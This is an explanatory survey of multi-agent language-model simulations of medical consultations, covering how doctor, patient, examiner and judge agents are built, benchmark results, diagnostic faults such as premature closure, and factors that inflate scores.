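# Multi-agent language-model systems for medical consultation: how a doctor agent questions, tests and diagnoses over several turns

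## What a consultation demands of a language model

Multi-agent systems for medical consultation are programs in which language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the roles in a medical consultation. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and a set of permitted actions, and several agents may run on the same model. The doctor agent starts with little more than the patient's complaint. It questions a patient agent, which answers from a written case, and orders examinations from an examiner agent, which returns the results. When the doctor agent gives its final diagnosis, another model, the judge, decides whether it matches the reference diagnosis for the case. Researchers use these simulations to measure how well language models conduct consultations and, more recently, to train them to do better.

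### One case, two consultations

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, ran such consultations on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. In their simulation, a single agent acts as both patient and examiner, answering the doctor agent's questions and returning test results. In one case, the patient was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, and the doctor agent had to find out what else was wrong.

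OpenAI's model o3, working alone as the doctor agent, began with a plausible suspicion of antibiotic toxicity and stuck with it. It ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Its final diagnosis was wrong, and the simulated bill was $3,431.

The consultation went differently when the case went to a panel, a set of doctor roles that discuss a case before they agree on one action. In the first round, the role in charge of hypotheses noted that the timing fitted a poison taken inside the hospital. Before ordering any test, the panel asked the patient about drinking hand sanitizer, and the patient admitted it. The panel then ordered a test for toxic alcohols, which showed raised acetone, and gave the correct diagnosis at a total cost of $795. The example shows how one question can lead to the correct diagnosis, but the panel's developers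 picked it, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The differential diagnosis is the ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings so far. The panel's list included a poison from the hospital ward from the start, so the panel asked about it. Two well-known faults can spoil the list. Anchoring means giving an early hypothesis too much weight when later evidence arrives. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. The faults often occur together, but the o3 consultation showed anchoring without premature closure. The model spent four times as much as the panel, but on the wrong line of inquiry.

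Both faults are familiar from human medicine. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* cites an analysis by Graber and colleagues of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, about three quarters of which involved errors of thinking. It names premature closure as the most common of these among physicians. In a pilot study with simulated emergencies, *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, anchoring was associated with premature closure and a delayed correct diagnosis. The study also notes that clinicians are more likely to look only for confirming evidence when information arrives piece by piece, as it does at the bedside and in a simulated consultation.

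Language models seem prone to the same faults. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Medical Multi-Agents with Clinical Consultation Flow for Dynamic Diagnosis*, found that an unaided doctor agent ended most consultations after only four or five turns, where a turn is one question or request and its reply. They attribute this to the model ending its questioning too soon, mixing questioning with deciding, and letting the patient's remarks push it off course.

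### Static and dynamic diagnosis

Most tests of medical ability in language models use static diagnosis, in which the model receives a complete case description and names the disease, often from a list of options. In dynamic diagnosis, the doctor agent receives findings only when it asks for them.

*An Automatic Evaluation Framework for Multi-turn Medical Consultations Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2023) turned questions from the US medical licensing examination into consultations. One question describes a 61-year-old man with chest pain whose father died of a heart attack at 62. The pain gets worse with large meals and spicy food and better with calcium carbonate, an antacid. He does not get breathless on exertion, and his electrocardiogram is normal. Together, these findings make the stomach a more likely source of the pain than the heart. In the consultation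 version, the patient only asks what is causing his chest pain after eating, and the doctor agent has to decide for itself to ask about antacids, exertion, family history and the electrocardiogram. The exam question's writer had already selected only the findings that help tell one disease from another.

A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model can ask good questions. It shows that the model can diagnose a disease from findings. A doctor agent must also use an incomplete differential diagnosis to choose which finding to seek next, and judge when it has enough. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tests these choices. The model may ask one question at a time, for at most 15 turns, and decides what to request, when to stop and how to turn the answers into a diagnosis and a recommended treatment.

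Liao and colleagues measured the difference by having the same model, GPT-3.5, answer the final multiple-choice question in every condition, so that only the information varied. On 1,127 exam questions, it was right 53.5% of the time with all the facts and 35.5% of the time with only the patient's opening request. When ChatGPT first questioned a simulated patient, for between four and five turns on average, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. A prompt that pushed ChatGPT to ask up to ten questions raised it to 39.3%, and an open model trained on example consultations reached 40.2%. Questioning recovered at best about a quarter of the 18 points lost when facts were missing. On a smaller set of 299 questions, however, accuracy was slightly higher with the shorter questioning than with the longer, though the difference was only about four questions.

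Wang and colleagues report a similar gap where the doctor agent had to write its own diagnosis instead of picking an option. They used 506 medical cases, and GPT-4o graded each result from 0 to 100. GPT-4 scored 31.56 for its diagnoses when it had to gather the information itself, and 58.89 when it received all the symptoms and examination results at the start (the full-information ceiling). In its own consultations, it scored about 60 for collecting symptoms but only 29 for examinations. Because even the ceiling is far below 100, GPT-4 seems to be limited both by what it finds out and by how well it interprets the findings.

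All these models are now old, and the gaps may well be larger or smaller in current ones. There is still reason to expect a gap, because a static test never requires a model to choose what to ask.

### The basic loop

Nearly every system of this kind runs the same loop. The doctor agent records what it knows, updates its differential diagnosis, chooses an action and receives a reply. *ClinDEF* (2025) allows three actions: ask, test and diagnose. Questions go to the patient agent, test orders go to the examiner agent, and a diagnosis ends the consultation.

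A language model works only from the text it receives at each step, so the system has to include a record of what is known every time. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) rebuilds this text at each turn from the findings released so far and the doctor agent's earlier actions, and leaves out the hidden parts of the case. The doctor agent then updates its list of possible diseases by moving them up or down or adding one not yet considered. Bayes' rule gives the exact calculation where the probabilities are known. Next, the doctor agent chooses between another question, an examination and a diagnosis. In *TrustMed-RL* it may also abstain, and the system ends the consultation if it reaches a length limit.

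The loop is much older than language models. *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) describes it in a program at MIT, using the example of a patient whose only known symptom is a persistent cough. The doctor enters the cough, and the program calculates a probability for each disease. It then weighs the cost of each available test against the information the test is expected to provide, and might request a chest X-ray. The doctor enters the result, and the program repeats the process until no remaining test is worth its cost. If the patient also had a sore ankle, a sorting routine could treat it as a separate problem, so that an irrelevant finding would not rule out the correct disease.

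### A decision with a hidden state

Several recent papers describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model from the mathematics of planning. In a decision process, each choice affects what comes next, and a reward measures how well things turn out. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken, not on how that state came about. "Partially observable" means that the decision-maker does not see the state and has to infer it from signs.

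In a consultation, the state is the patient's true condition. The actions are the questions, examinations and final diagnosis, and the observations are the replies. The reward is given for a correct diagnosis, sometimes with a deduction for the cost of tests. Because the doctor agent cannot see the state, it must act on a belief about the patient's condition. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of the field, defines this belief as a probability for each possible state, based on everything said so far. *MedAction* (2026) uses a ranked differential diagnosis instead. This ranking is an approximation, possibly a loose one, because the model writes it as text and nothing forces it to obey the rules of probability.

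*MedAction* defines the hidden information as the correct diagnosis, while *EvoClinician* (2026) defines it as the patient's complete case file. The wider definition is closer to a doctor's real position. Before the panel asked about hand sanitizer, it knew neither the diagnosis nor what the patient had been drinking, and it had to guess that there was something to find out.

Because the state is hidden, an action can be worth taking purely for what it reveals. Asking about hand sanitizer changed nothing in the patient's body, but it changed which test made sense next. For the same reason, there is no fixed right moment to stop. A doctor who is 90% sure of a harmless illness may reasonably stop if the alternative is also harmless, but should probably carry on if the alternative is cancer. Gorry's early programs assigned numerical penalties to wrong diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*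 (Borst, 1999), a look back at that work, gives the example of a penalty of 1,000,000 for calling a malignant tumour benign and 100,000 for the opposite mistake.

Gorry assumed that every test is accurate and that no test alters the patient's condition, though some real test results are wrong. A simulation that takes its answers from a fixed case file makes a similar simplification, because the illness cannot progress while the doctor agent deliberates, as it can in a real patient.

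### From Bayesian programs to simulated consultations

Ledley and Lusted proposed a probabilistic model for medical diagnosis in 1959, and Homer Warner's group applied one to congenital heart disease in 1961 (Toronto, Veasy and Warner, 1963, *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*). Warner's program needed all the findings at the outset. The program in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) also chose the next test, and its version for heart disease covered 35 diseases and 57 signs and symptoms. Such programs could be very accurate. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz) reports that de Dombal's system for acute abdominal pain was right in more than 90% of cases, against 65% to 80% for expert physicians. But the programs needed many probabilities. If patients can have several diseases at once and findings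 can depend on one another, ten diseases and ten findings require more than a million. Even if each patient has only one disease and findings are independent once the disease is known, Gorry and Barnett's 35 diseases and 57 signs and symptoms require about two thousand. Few fields had the data, so experts had to supply estimates. Pathfinder, a program for lymph-node diseases, needed more than 14,000 probabilities, most of which came from experts (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992, *Toward Normative Expert Systems*). Besides the labour of collecting probabilities, Henrion and colleagues mention poor user interfaces, a bad fit with doctors' working habits and the appeal of rival systems built from if–then rules as obstacles.

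Language models removed the need to enter these numbers by hand, because they learn associations between findings and diseases from their training text. But they lack an explicit probability for each disease and an explicit rule for choosing the next test, so researchers had to test whether a model with medical knowledge would use it to ask questions. In 2023 Liao and colleagues built what they believed was the first benchmark for this, with ChatGPT as the patient. They noticed that ChatGPT did not usually ask questions unprompted, and that it tended to draw a conclusion within five rounds when told to act as a doctor. According to Nori and colleagues, Li and colleagues also tested information gathering in 2024, using short exam questions and a doctor agent that could only question the patient. In Nori and colleagues' own 2025 simulation, cases run to several pages each, and the doctor agent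 can order any test it can name, but each test has a price.

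## Simulated patients, examiners and judges

Every simulated consultation starts from a written case. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) prints one in full. A 45-year-old man felt sudden chest tightness and shortness of breath while walking his dog. He takes medicines for high blood pressure and cholesterol, and has smoked half a pack of cigarettes a day for 20 years. His pulse is a little fast and his lungs sound clear. His electrocardiogram, chest X-ray and troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) are normal. But his D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting) is raised, and a CT scan of the lung arteries shows a clot in the right lung. The last line of the file gives the diagnosis, pulmonary embolism.

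Anyone who reads this file from start to finish reaches the answer without searching for it. AgentClinic turns the file into a consultation by giving each agent only part of it.

### One case file, four agents

The doctor agent receives a one-line instruction to diagnose a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. The patient agent receives the man's history, symptoms and habits, and the symptoms he denies, such as cough, fever and leg swelling. It is instructed to answer in one to three sentences, describe symptoms only when asked and never name the disease. The examiner agent holds the physical findings and test results, and the judge holds the correct diagnosis.

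The doctor agent has 20 questions, and each test it orders counts as one. If it orders only an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray and a troponin test, all three come back normal, and it doesn't receive the D-dimer or CT results. It has to suspect a clot and order the test that would show one. When it gives a diagnosis, the judge compares its text with the reference and replies only yes or no. The judge needs some medical knowledge because the doctor agent may write "PE" for pulmonary embolism or put the diagnosis in a long sentence.

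Schmidgall and colleagues made 215 such cases from US licensing exam questions, 120 from illustrated case challenges in the New England Journal of Medicine and 200 from hospital records. GPT-4 put the exam questions and hospital records into the file format, and people checked the results. The hospital cases include only patients with a single diagnosis, so that each case has one correct answer. About 34,000 of the 40,000 patients in the database had more than one diagnosis, so the simulation leaves out the most common kind of hospital patient. On the exam cases, accuracy ranged from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 62.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are old, but *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, still uses the environment, with the same default of 20 turns and a yes-or-no judge.

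*AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses 506 real medical records collected from a Chinese website. The patient agent gets whatever a patient could tell a doctor, the examiner agent gets the test reports, and the judge, called the chief physician, gets everything. GPT-4 writes each patient's opening complaint and makes up a personality for them. The patient agent also carries messages between the doctor and examiner agents. When the doctor agent recommends a scan, for example, the patient agent asks the examiner agent for it and reports the result back.

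The examiner agent in AI Hospital first checks whether a request names a specific test, and looks up the result only if it does. Without this check, a doctor agent could learn everything by asking for the latest results. Fan and colleagues tried 50 such requests, and the examiner agent refused them all. Medical students checked 50 consultations for each of four doctor models. They found that 98.1% to 99.7% of the patient agent's answers were true to the record, and that the examiner agent handled at least 98.2% of test requests correctly.

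Under the scoring scheme, Multi-View Medical Evaluation (MVME), the doctor agent ends by writing a report on symptoms, examinations, diagnosis, reasons and treatment. GPT-4, as judge, marks each of the five parts from 1 to 4 against the record, and Fan and colleagues rescale the marks to run from 0 to 100. GPT-4 as doctor agent scored 29.36 for diagnosis, against a full-information ceiling of 58.89. As a check that doesn't depend on a model's marks, Fan and colleagues also matched the diseases in each report to standard disease codes and measured the overlap with the record. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 30.26 in consultation and 46.88 with all the findings, a smaller but still large gap.

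They also reviewed 219 cases in which GPT-4 got the lowest mark for its diagnosis. In 99 of them, it had left out a necessary examination. It missed one patient's gallstones, for instance, because it never recommended an abdominal ultrasound. In 52, it diagnosed a complication, such as swollen feet, but overlooked the underlying disease, such as diabetes. In the remaining 68, it made an error of judgment, sometimes even when it had all the facts.

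### When the case file is silent

No case file covers everything a doctor might ask. The file on the man with chest pain gives his temperature, blood pressure, pulse and breathing rate, but not his blood oxygen, which is one of the first things a doctor would check. The builder of a simulation has to decide how the agents reply when the file has no answer, and that choice affects how hard the task is and what the score means.

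AgentClinic's examiner agent is allowed to answer "Normal Readings" to any request its file does not cover, and AI Hospital's examiner reports no abnormality in the same situation. This is reasonable if the original doctor did the test and would have written down anything unusual, but misleading if nobody did it. For example, a normal oxygen level counts slightly against a clot in the lung. If a patient has a clot but nobody measured their oxygen, a doctor agent that sensibly asks for the level may receive false evidence against the correct diagnosis.

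Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) designed the patient agent in *MeDxAgent* to say "I don't know". Their benchmark, MeDxBench, has 4,421 cases from five public collections of exam questions, clinical vignettes and published case reports. They kept only cases that call for a diagnosis, dropped those that need an image and removed duplicates. They also deleted every explicit mention of the diagnosis and checked by hand that this removed no clinical evidence. More than half of the 4,113 different diagnoses are rare, affecting fewer than one person in 2,000. The benchmark has no separate examiner agent. The doctor agent asks the patient agent whether a test result exists, and the patient agent reports it in plain language. The patient agent has the whole case description but not the reference diagnosis.

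The argument for this rule is that the patient agent cannot reveal an answer it doesn't have. The protection is only partial, because GPT-4o plays the patient and can diagnose about two thirds of these cases from the full description. Most of the protection comes from the instruction to answer from the text and infer nothing. To test how well the patient agent followed it, Sanghvi and colleagues had a language model check 84,739 replies, and it rated 97.2% of them accurate. In most of the errors the patient agent left out something in the file, and in 457 it invented something. At about 19 replies per consultation, that is roughly one faulty reply for every two consultations.

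Under this rule, the simulated patient answered "I don't know" in about 60% of turns, and Sanghvi and colleagues concede that real patients rarely talk like that. The doctor agent's instructions tell it to change the subject when the patient keeps saying "I don't know", which steers it towards whatever the case writer chose to record. Across the versions of the doctor agent that they tested, accuracy fell as the share of "I don't know" answers rose (correlation −0.79). Better questions would produce that pattern, but so would skill at guessing what a case report is likely to contain.

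In the simulation by Nori and colleagues, one agent, the Gatekeeper, plays both patient and examiner. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and has the complete case file, including the diagnosis. In pilot studies, it replied "Not Available" when the published case lacked an answer. Nori and colleagues noticed that the doctor agent could infer from this which requests departed from the path taken in the published case, and that the reply discouraged valid lines of reasoning. They therefore had the Gatekeeper make up a realistic finding that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

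Physicians wrote rules to keep the Gatekeeper from giving the doctor agent extra help. It gives only what a clinician could learn from the question asked or the test ordered, and it doesn't interpret results or offer impressions. It refuses vague requests, so the doctor agent has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". It reveals a finding that would by itself settle the diagnosis only if the doctor agent orders the exact test that shows it.

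Nori and colleagues publish one transcript that labels each reply as taken from the case or made up. The panel acting as the doctor could not see these labels. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The panel first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and ordered a blood test for it, which returned a made-up normal result. The panel then moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues, to the top of its list. It named the pattern of cells in a biopsy that would prove the disease and the change in the leg bones that would support it. The biopsy and X-rays showed these findings, but both results were made up. Only the last test, for a genetic mutation in the tissue, had a real result. The diagnosis was correct, although 12 of the 21 replies were made up.

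The Gatekeeper made no mistake in this transcript by its own standard, since the woman did have the disease and her biopsy probably would have looked like that. But a model that has been given the diagnosis is likely to produce textbook results, while real biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue and sick patients sometimes have normal X-rays. Sanghvi and colleagues list this practice among the ways that simulations leak the diagnosis.

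Nori and colleagues checked for leaks. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, real and invented, for hints, unrequested results and interpretations. They flagged eight as possible problems, but after discussion agreed that none had given away the diagnosis. This is good evidence against crude leaks, but weaker evidence on whether invented results are more clear-cut than real ones, since a reply can pass this review and still be more clear-cut than a real result would be. A direct test would be to delete known results from the case files and compare them with what the Gatekeeper invents in their place.

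Neither rule is clearly better. Answering "I don't know" probably makes the task too hard, because it withholds results that a real doctor could get, although the missing results also give a hint. Inventing results lets the doctor agent follow any reasonable line of inquiry, but it probably makes the task too easy near the end, when the confirming tests come in.

### Judging the diagnosis

Doctors can describe the same illness in different words, so the judge has to decide which differences matter. In Nori and colleagues' simulation, the judge is o3, which scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on a scale that physicians wrote. A 4 means the main disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly off, and treatment would hardly change. A 3 means the general category is right but the diagnosis has a serious error, such as the wrong cause or part of the body. Scores of 4 and 5 count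 as correct.

To test the judge, physicians marked 56 diagnoses from the most accurate AI system and 56 from human doctors. Nori and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the judge and a physician each mark 80% of diagnoses as correct. If they marked at random at that rate, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69.

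Kappa was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human doctors'. These figures understate the judge's reliability, because the judge and the physicians disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses. With so few disagreements, one case more or less changes kappa considerably, so the difference between the two values means little. In four of the five, the physicians thought that the judge had been too strict. This gives some reassurance that the judge did not favour the AI system, which also ran on o3. Schmidgall and colleagues cite evidence that language models recognise and favour their own text.

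Other judges apply different rules. In MeDxBench, a more specific diagnosis than the reference counts as correct and a more general one as wrong, so "melanoma" would fail if the reference were a particular kind of melanoma. In the 546 cases with several reference diagnoses, matching any one is enough. These differences in rules are one reason not to compare accuracy across benchmarks. Sanghvi and colleagues' system, running on GPT-4o, got 66.6% on a set of published case reports under their rules and 43.3% on the same collection under the set-up of VivaBench, an earlier benchmark. The rest of the procedure also differed, so the judge may account for only part of the 23-point gap.

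A judge can also score more than the diagnosis. *AutoMedic* (2025) automatically converts existing question sets into patient profiles and has two agents hold the consultation. It scores the doctor agent on accuracy, efficiency and strategy, empathy, and robustness. Human experts validated the findings.

### More lifelike patients

Three clinicians rated 20 of AgentClinic's consultations for realism on a scale of 1 to 10. The patient agent averaged 6.7 and the examiner agent 6.3. The clinicians complained that the patient agent talked too much and repeated the doctor's question back, and that the examiner agent sometimes returned only some of the values in a blood test.

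The model that plays the patient may also affect the doctor agent's score. With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy was 52% with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, an open model. These differences are small for 215 cases and could be due to chance. Schmidgall and colleagues noticed that the GPT-4 patient tended to volunteer more information. When asked about recent infections, for example, it mentioned two colds and a stomach bug, whereas GPT-3.5 was more likely to repeat the question.

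Medical schools have long used standardised patients, actors who learn a case and play it for students, and much of the work on lifelike patient agents aims to replace them. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoPatient, in which the patient agent improves with practice, without retraining the model. The patient agent draws on 5,000 profiles with different families, schooling, incomes and personalities. Doctor agents question the patient agent, and the system stores each good answer with the question, the relevant part of the record and the instructions that mattered most. When a similar question comes up, the system gives the patient agent the stored answers as examples. The doctor agents also improve, by storing sequences of questions that worked well.

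To test whether the patient agent could be tricked, Du and colleagues inserted five questions into consultations of at most ten turns. The questions were designed to make it reveal things a doctor shouldn't get so easily, such as the name of the disease. After practising on 200 cases, EvoPatient scored 0.94 out of 1 for resisting these questions, against 0.82 for the best alternative and 0.67 for a model that only reasoned step by step. It also scored highest for staying faithful to the record, at 0.88. The measure of relevance is less convincing because it is based on how similar the question and answer are in meaning. It may therefore reward a patient agent for repeating the question, which the clinicians disliked in AgentClinic.

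*A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* (2026) splits the simulated patient into five agents. One builds the personality, one retrieves facts from the case, one analyses the student's question, one writes the reply and one checks it before the student sees it. With the best of the three models tried, physicians rated 1.28% of the system's replies as misleading, compared with 4.72% for a single model playing the whole part. The system did less well with leading questions, such as one insisting that cold water must have hurt the patient's tooth. This weakness also matters for diagnosis, because a doctor agent that has anchored on an early idea is likely to ask leading questions.

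It is hard to measure how far simulated patients differ from real ones, partly because privacy rules keep researchers from seeing most real consultations. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses conversations with human actors instead, and notes that they are an imperfect standard. Some differences are fairly clear, though. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) reports that evaluations repeatedly find an "empathy gap", where the talk is fluent but the relationship feels different to learners. It also mentions shifting personalities and made-up clinical details. According to *EmoPatient* (2026), which simulates patients in palliative care, most simulators still treat emotion as a side issue.

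For diagnosis, the most important difference between simulated and real patients may be that simulated patients are too much alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real people who have the same total score on a symptom questionnaire. Real people reach that total through different symptoms, such as poor sleep in one person and low mood in another. The simulated patients answer like an average patient, and neither new prompts nor larger models make them as varied as real people. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile reduces the problem. This suggests that the problem is smaller in simulations built from individual records, such as AI Hospital, than in those where a model invents the patient from a short description. When simulated patients are too typical, a doctor agent that knows only the typical form of a disease will look better than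 it should.

### What can inflate a score

Multiple-choice options are the most obvious help a doctor agent can get. With five options, an agent that has learned nothing about the patient still gets one case in five right on average by guessing, and it can see which diseases to consider. Schmidgall and colleagues removed the options from their journal cases and then looked at GPT-4's wrong answers. In 60% of them, GPT-4 had still named one of the original options. In the other 40%, the options would have ruled out its answer.

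The opening line of a case can give the doctor agent information it should have to ask or test for. Sanghvi and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for starting with the first sentence of the case description, and their own doctor agent begins by asking what brings the patient in. Nori and colleagues' cases open with a short summary, which often contains more than a patient would know. The summary for the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease includes a scan finding, thickened tissue around the heart and blood vessels. Another case opens with shadows on the lungs, a blood count and the fact that the patient is in Argentina. Converting a case into labelled fields also occasionally leaves a phrase in one of them that gives the diagnosis away.

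Nori and colleagues' simulation includes no patients who are healthy or have harmless complaints, so a doctor agent loses no accuracy by always suspecting something rare, and researchers can't measure how often it would alarm a healthy person.

The hardest problem to rule out is that the model saw the case during training. Training data often includes exam questions and published case reports, and Fan and colleagues' records were openly available online. In MeDxBench, GPT-4o was given the full description and named the correct disease in 92.0% of the case reports from PubMed, a database of medical papers, but in only 31.7% of another set of published case reports. The second set may be harder, but Sanghvi and colleagues suspect that the model had seen some of the first. Schmidgall and colleagues have the same worry about their exam cases, though they are somewhat reassured that a model's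 exam score hardly predicts its score in consultation. This is weak evidence, because a model can memorise an exam question and still fail to recognise it when given the facts one at a time.

Using new cases is a better safeguard. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent of their 304 cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and the AI systems did at least as well on these as on the rest. They also ran the Erdheim-Chester case on the day the journal published it. But this protection weakens over time. The 56 cases date from 2024 and 2025, so models released since then may well have trained on them.

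## Dividing the consultation into phases

A doctor agent has to decide what to do first. Human doctors mostly follow a rough order. Byrne and Long's model divides the consultation into five phases: establishing a relationship, finding out why the patient has come, examining the patient, making a diagnosis and prescribing treatment. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) uses this model to label transcripts.

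A doctor agent with no such order may skip most of the consultation. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia at its first step, without requesting any laboratory tests. The patient had acute leukaemia, and a blood count would have pointed to it.

### A menu for each phase

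Wang and colleagues designed their framework to counter the three causes of premature closure they name: stopping too soon, mixing questioning with diagnosing, and disruption by the patient. It makes the doctor agent follow a shortened version of the order used in human consultations. In the inquiry phase, the agent collects symptoms and forms an initial diagnosis. In the examination phase, it chooses tests that could confirm or challenge that diagnosis. In the diagnosis phase, it analyses the results and decides.

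Each phase has its own list of actions, which Wang and colleagues produced by having GPT summarise a medical textbook. At each turn, the doctor agent reads its stored record of the patient, picks a phase, then picks an action from that phase's list and words it for this patient. For example, it might choose inquiry, then the main complaint, and ask whether the patient has a headache.

Because the agent chooses a phase at every turn, it can go back as well as forward. Wang and colleagues call a step towards the diagnosis a progressive action and a return to an earlier phase a retrospective action.

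### A consultation that goes back

One patient record in Fan and colleagues' paper, for a 28-year-old office worker, shows why a backward move can matter. The consultation below is invented. Her answers come from the record, but here she mentions her earlier treatment only when the doctor agent asks.

The patient says her periods have stopped and she has pain low in her abdomen. The doctor agent chooses the inquiry phase and asks about the pain. It began four months ago, lasts three to five days, goes away by itself and returns about 20 days later. The agent moves to the examination phase and orders a pregnancy test, which is negative, and hormone tests, which are normal. An ultrasound shows a small pocket of fluid inside the womb.

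These findings suggest that she is still menstruating but the blood cannot get out. The agent has not yet asked about anything that could have caused a blockage, so it returns to the inquiry phase and asks about past operations. She had an abortion six months ago, and doctors carried out a second procedure soon afterwards to remove leftover tissue. Both can scar the womb. The agent moves to the diagnosis phase and diagnoses adhesions, bands of scar tissue that are blocking the womb and its neck. The diagnosis in her record is the same, except that it also includes a polyp, which the surgeons found only when they operated.

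### Results on the hospital records

Wang and colleagues tested the framework on the 506 records of the MVME benchmark, with GPT-4o as judge. They ran Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, each with and without the phases.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Qwen-Max alone | Qwen-Max with phases | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepSeek-V3 with phases | GPT-4 with all findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 64.9 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 75.0 | supplied |
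| Examinations | 35.2 | 63.3 | 36.4 | 61.3 | supplied |
| Diagnosis | 32.9 | 49.8 | 36.6 | 46.7 | 58.9 |
| F1 | 29.6 | 40.3 | 33.2 | 39.1 | 46.9 |

F1 measures the overlap between the diseases that the doctor agent names and those in the record. It combines precision (P), the share of the named diseases that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the recorded diseases that the agent names:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

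Suppose the office worker's record counts as three diseases: adhesions in the neck of the womb, adhesions inside it and the polyp. A doctor agent that correctly names the adhesions inside the womb but wrongly adds endometriosis has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.4, or 40 on this scale. Most of the gain in F1 came from recall. With DeepSeek-V3, recall rose from 24.8 to 31.7, while precision stayed at about 50.

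Consultations also grew longer. Qwen-Max alone usually stopped after four or five turns. With the phases, consultations most often lasted eight turns, and their length varied more from patient to patient.

On the diagnosis score, the phases closed about two thirds of the gap between Qwen-Max alone and the full-information ceiling, but this comparison is weak. The ceiling is GPT-4's score, and nobody tested Qwen-Max with the complete records. The ceiling scores also match those of Fan and colleagues almost exactly, so Wang and colleagues seem to have taken them from that earlier study, which used GPT-4 as the judge. The choice of judge affects the scores, since GPT-4 gave Qwen-Max's unaided diagnoses an average of 26.5 and GPT-4o gave them 32.9.

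Qwen-Max's unaided F1 is also identical to the figure Fan and colleagues reported, which suggests that Wang and colleagues reused the earlier consultations as their baseline. If Alibaba updated Qwen-Max between the two studies, part of the apparent gain would come from a better model. DeepSeek-V3 does not appear in the earlier study, so its comparison is probably more reliable. Its gains are smaller, about 10 points for diagnosis and 6 for F1.

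### Where the gain comes from

Wang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. They include a reward in their formal description but give it no values and describe no training. The gain therefore appears to come from structured prompting. In *TrustMed-RL*, the phase and the menu are also part of the environment, but training changes the doctor agent's weights.

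In MVME, the doctor agent's standard instructions were to keep asking questions and not to diagnose too early, but the models still stopped after a few turns. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, likewise found that safety instructions reduced premature closure in five leading models but did not eliminate it. A menu may work better than such instructions because it gives the model something specific to ask next.

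The large rise in the examination score is partly due to how the benchmark marks it. The judge rates how completely the doctor agent's tests cover those in the record, with no penalty for unnecessary ones. An agent that orders more tests from a list will therefore tend to score better, whether or not it chose them well. Wang and colleagues don't report how many tests each version ordered, but the rise in the diagnosis score suggests that at least some of the extra tests were useful.

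They also applied their method to one phase at a time. Guiding only the diagnosis phase raised the examination score from 35.2 to 38.9, guiding only the examination phase raised it to 43.0, and guiding only inquiry raised it to 45.9. Surprisingly, guiding the questions improved the choice of tests more than guiding the tests did, though a doctor agent that knows more about the symptoms has a better idea of what to test for. Guiding all three phases raised the score to 63.3, a larger gain than the three separate gains combined. On the quality of the reasoning, the single-phase versions scored between 40.8 and 43.5, too close together to rank with confidence. This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the phases from that of the textbook menus or the backward moves.

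### Strict phases and flexible ones

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) provides independent evidence for separating questioning from decision-making. It gave models each case in pieces. When the diagnostic question came at the start and the models could answer whenever they were ready, they gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. When the question came only at the end, accuracy returned to nearly the level the models reached with the whole case at once. The models did not have to ask for any information, so the result supports delaying the decision but provides little evidence on how to question a patient.

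*Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegle, a system that strictly separates gathering information from diagnosis. Aegle first records the patient's history, physical examination and test results in a structured note, until every required field is filled or the patient cannot supply the missing information. It then freezes the note and diagnoses from it alone. On ClinicalBench, a collection of Chinese hospital cases, Aegle diagnosed 46.9% correctly, compared with 25.6% for the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, working alone and 39.6% for that model when prompted to reason step by step. Aegle also uses several specialist agents, so the freeze is only one possible reason for the gain.

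DeepSeek-V3.2 alone averaged about 20 turns on these cases, twice as many as Aegle, so it was not stopping too early. Longer consultations don't by themselves lead to better diagnoses, and the increase from four or five turns to eight may not explain the gain in Wang and colleagues' study.

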